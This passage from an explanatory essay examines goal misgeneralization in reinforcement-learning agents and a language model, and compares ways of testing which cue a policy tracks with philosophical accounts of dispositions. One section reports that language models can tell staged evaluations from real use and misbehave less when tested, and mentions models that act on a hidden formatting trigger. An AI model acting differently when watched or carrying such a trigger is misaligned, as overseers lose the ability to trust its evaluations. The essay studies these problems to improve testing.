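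Experimenters could similarly test which cue a policy tracks in an easy setting, rather than in a long and dangerous level that the agent must get through to reach the coin. They could place the agent at a junction, with the coin two steps one way and the proxy two steps the other, and record its first move. Very little can then go wrong between the agent's response to the cues and the result. But an agent may go for a coin two steps away and ignore one twenty steps away, so the easy test supports a narrower conclusion.

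### An upside-down view and a bad guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed differently under two shifts. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changed each episode. It received a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

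When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always used a wrong order, the agent followed it competently past the obstacles and repeatedly collected negative rewards. They class only the second result as goal misgeneralization. They note that the agent's competence made the outcome worse, because an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

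Shah and colleagues say that a model is capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with training a new model from scratch. They call this definition provisional. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when the model is capable of pursuing the intended goal in the test setting, but its behaviour there without tuning fits some other goal and not the intended one.

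In their experiment with the language model Gopher, the model's capability clearly survived the shift. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When a user asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" After the user supplied the number, it correctly answered 8, so an inability to do the sum doesn't explain the needless question.

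The CoinRun case is less clear. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires only that the policy acts in a goal-directed way and earns little reward. If the agent could not recognize displaced coins even after a little tuning, its run to the end of the level would meet that definition but count as a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition. The agents that learned to fetch displaced coins came from separate training runs, so a direct check would be to train the original agent briefly on displaced coins.

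Even that check would leave some doubt. If the agent improved quickly, it might already have been able to see the coins and only had to learn to go to them, or it might have learned to see them easily during tuning. Tuning also changes the weights, so the check shows what a similar policy can do rather than what the original could.

### Comparing "agents" with "devices"

Langosco and colleagues' formal method for separating the two kinds of failure follows work by Laurent Orseau and others from 2018. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ. On the "agent" explanation, the policy is pursuing some reward R. On the "device" explanation, it follows a fixed table d that links observations to actions and has no goal. Each explanation averages over many candidates:

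p_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) × P(R), summed over rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) × P(d), summed over devices d.

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test and p_agent is greater than p_device on average for its trajectories.

The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, using rules they wrote to generate the trajectories instead of a trained network. In three of the four cases, the policy took the shortest path from a random starting square to a fixed goal (ordinary behaviour), to the old location of a goal that had moved (goal misgeneralization), or to the moved goal itself (robust behaviour). In the fourth, a capability failure, it moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed the usual route from start to goal, which it then followed.

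In the table, a lower figure for −log p means that the explanation predicts the trajectory better.

| Trajectory | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If these are natural logarithms, the agent explanation makes the misgeneralizing trajectory about 8 million times as probable as the device explanation does. The capability failure favours a device by only about 14 to 1. A policy that chooses at random among four moves gives any particular 50-step path a negative log-probability of 50 × ln 4, or about 69. This comparison is rough because the scripted paths may have varied in length, but it suggests that neither explanation predicted the wandering much better than chance, and "device" seems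 to mean little more here than that the policy was not heading for any of the listed goals.

The method therefore depends on which goals are listed. Langosco and colleagues included a separate goal for reaching each accessible square, plus the goal of reaching the designated square wherever it was, and treated them all as equally likely in advance. A policy that competently patrolled between two corners would match none of these goals and might count as a device.

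A longer list also makes each goal less likely in advance. The grid allows at most 401 candidates. If we added goals until there were ten billion, all equally likely, and none of the new ones fitted the misgeneralizing path, that path's figure under the agent explanation would rise from 14.1 to about 31, slightly worse than the device explanation's 30.

More importantly, the method does not distinguish a policy that sees the moved goal and ignores it from one that cannot see it. Both could take the same path to the old location, and the method would then assign each a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The comparison can identify incoherent behaviour, but showing why a coherent policy missed the target requires other tests.

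### Finks, masks and mimics

Philosophers have studied similar problems with simpler objects. On the simplest account, an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three kinds of counterexample to this account.

C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device, an "electro-fink", that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, even though it is not disposed to. Working in reverse, the device could make a live wire go dead just before contact. A fink is anything that adds or removes a disposition in this way at the moment of the test.

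A mask leaves the disposition in place but stops it from showing. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but it will not break when someone strikes it. Alexander Bird calls such interference an "antidote".

A mimic makes an object respond as if it had a disposition that it lacks. In David Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a person who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, even though it isn't disposed to break.

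Lewis points out in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that we often change an object's dispositions, as glass-blowers do when they treat a new joint to make it less fragile, and that the stimulus itself might cause such a change. He therefore proposes that an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that, *if the object kept it for long enough*, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. This handles the live wire, because we can ask what would happen if the wire stayed as it was. It doesn't handle the packed glass, which keeps its structure and still does not break. For such cases, Lewis suggests describing the stimulus more exactly, by saying that the glass is disposed to break when struck without packing.

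All three have counterparts in tests of policies. An agent that runs into the coin on its way to the end of the level mimics an agent that tracks coins. A locked door in front of the coin is a mask. The reduction of the image in the colour-shape maze is also a mask, because it happened before the image reached the network, and the same network might have gone to a line it could see.

It is less obvious whether a policy's own poor vision can mask a disposition. Some philosophers answer Kripke by saying that a person is disposed to follow the rule but that her other dispositions sometimes interfere. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird object that some of this interference is relatively permanent and comes from within the person, so we cannot treat the rule-following disposition as present but hidden. By the same argument, if a network's weights make it ignore coins in the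 upper half of the image, it has no hidden disposition to fetch them.

Others accept masks that are internal to the object. The cross-maze rats are a good example for their side, because the rats' knowledge of the food's location guided them again once lidocaine had silenced a competing brain region. However, a policy's designers can reasonably ignore the dispute if they only want to know what the policy will do with its current weights.

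### Policies that change during the test

A policy that keeps learning after a shift can behave like Martin's wire. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees, which grew back faster when more were left. The agent learned continuously in a world that was never reset. At first it rarely chopped any trees. As it improved, it kept chopping even when only one to three were left, and it cleared the trees from most of the 256 copies of its world. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave the trees alone when they were scarce.

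Living in a cleared forest thus removed the agent's disposition to chop the last trees. An observer who waited for its behaviour to settle would have missed this disposition. Shah and colleagues measured it by evaluating the policy at various points in training. This is in effect Lewis's solution, because a saved copy keeps the weights it had when the test began. In another version of the experiment, trees could not grow back once all of them were gone. The agent still destroyed them all and could not recover.

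A policy with memory can also adapt within an episode while its weights stay the same. Shah and colleagues would have liked the agent with the anti-expert to follow that guide to the first wrong sphere, register the negative reward, and begin to explore. Its early moves would have suggested that it tracked the guide, and its later ones that it tracked the correct order. But this would not have been a fink, since the frozen policy would already have had the disposition to change course after a bad reward. Researchers who test such a policy have to let each episode run long enough for it to react.

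The actual agent kept following the anti-expert, even though its input included its past rewards. It may have detected the bad rewards without responding to them, or it may never have learned to use rewards as a cue because following the expert had worked so well in training. A policy can receive a cue as input without detecting it in any useful sense.

### Models that recognize a test

Several research groups reported in 2025 that leading language models can often distinguish a staged evaluation from ordinary use, and that some models misbehave less when they do. A frozen model was already disposed to respond one way to inputs that look like tests and another way to inputs that don't, so this only resembles a fink, in which the test would remove the bad disposition it was meant to reveal. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code are similar, but their behaviour depended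 on a request for Python formatting instead of signs of a test.

Signs of a test are therefore an extra cue that recreates the original ambiguity. If every evaluation contains them, "pursue the target" and "pursue the target when there are signs of a test" predict the same results. The second rule was not a serious candidate for the CoinRun agent, because nothing in the image shows whether a level is a test. A language model's input may well show this, for example through an implausible scenario or characters with stock names.

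Researchers can try to vary this cue independently by making evaluations more realistic or by adding signs of a test to ordinary requests. They also have an advantage over someone studying how a person behaves in private, because a frozen model can respond only to its input, not to the mere fact of being watched. If researchers record real inputs and later give exactly the same ones to a copy of the model, its response probabilities will be the same as they were in use.

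This works well for single answers. In a long task, the copy may soon do something the original did not, and the recording cannot show what would have happened next. The researchers then have to simulate the rest, which may bring back signs that this is a test.

### Dispositions that come in degrees

Manley and Wasserman's analysis suits partial dispositions because it allows for degrees. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, they point out that a conditional such as "it would break if struck" does not come in degrees, so it cannot express that one glass is more fragile than another. On their proposal, the more fragile glass would break in a greater proportion of the cases in which something strikes it.

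Finks and masks then need no special treatment. Packing protects a fragile glass in some cases, but the glass still breaks in enough of the others to count as fragile. A steel bar might break in a few strange cases, but too few to make it fragile.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are infinitely many possible cases, and that a proportion of them is hard to interpret. This is less of a problem for a game whose levels come from a program, because the program determines how likely each level is. If an agent would go to the coin in 70% of such levels, a sample of 1,000 levels will estimate this share with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The share still depends on the choice of program.

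Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld gives an example of a partial disposition. An agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it, but a shield destroys the next monster that attacks. In the 25-step training episodes, monsters were nearly always present, so an agent could do well by preferring shields either always or only while there were monsters. In 200-step tests, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early on, after which shields were useless.

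The agent trained on short episodes kept collecting more shields and fewer apples than one trained on episodes of 200 steps. But it responded somewhat to the change, and Shah and colleagues place it in the middle of a spectrum between the two goals. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200 steps.

A success rate alone does not show why an agent fails. Suppose an agent fetches the coin in 30% of levels when it could also go to the right-hand end. The experimenters then block the right-hand end but leave the coin within reach. If the agent now fetches the coin in 95% of levels, the other cue caused most of its earlier failures. If it fetches the coin in only 35%, it probably has trouble finding or reaching coins, whatever else is in the level.

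### How far from training can a test still settle the matter?

A frozen policy's action probabilities are as definite for an upside-down image as for an ordinary one, but definite responses need not follow either cue.

The size of a change is a poor guide to whether an agent will lose its ability to act. Turning an image upside down removes no object and changes no colour, yet it left Shah and colleagues' agent stuck. The anti-expert made the guide's path harmful to follow, but the agent moved as skilfully as before.

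A better guide is to check at each stage whether the policy can still find and reach each cue when the other is unavailable. Imagine that experimenters gradually darken the CoinRun images and get these results:

| Darkening | Fetches the coin when only the coin is available | Reaches the end when only the end is available | Goes to the end first, out of levels where it reaches either |
|---|---|---|---|
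| None | 96% | 97% | 90% |
| Slight | 94% | 96% | 88% |
| Moderate | 52% | 91% | 95% |
| Severe | 8% | 11% | 55% |

With little or no darkening, the agent can do both tasks and usually goes to the end, which supports the claim that it tracks the end and not the coin. With moderate darkening, it goes to the end even more often, but this may be only because it can no longer find many of the coins. With severe darkening, the 55% figure comes from the few levels in which the agent reached anything, so it isn't evidence of a weaker preference for the end. The agent's dispositions do still show that it tracks neither cue in the dark levels.
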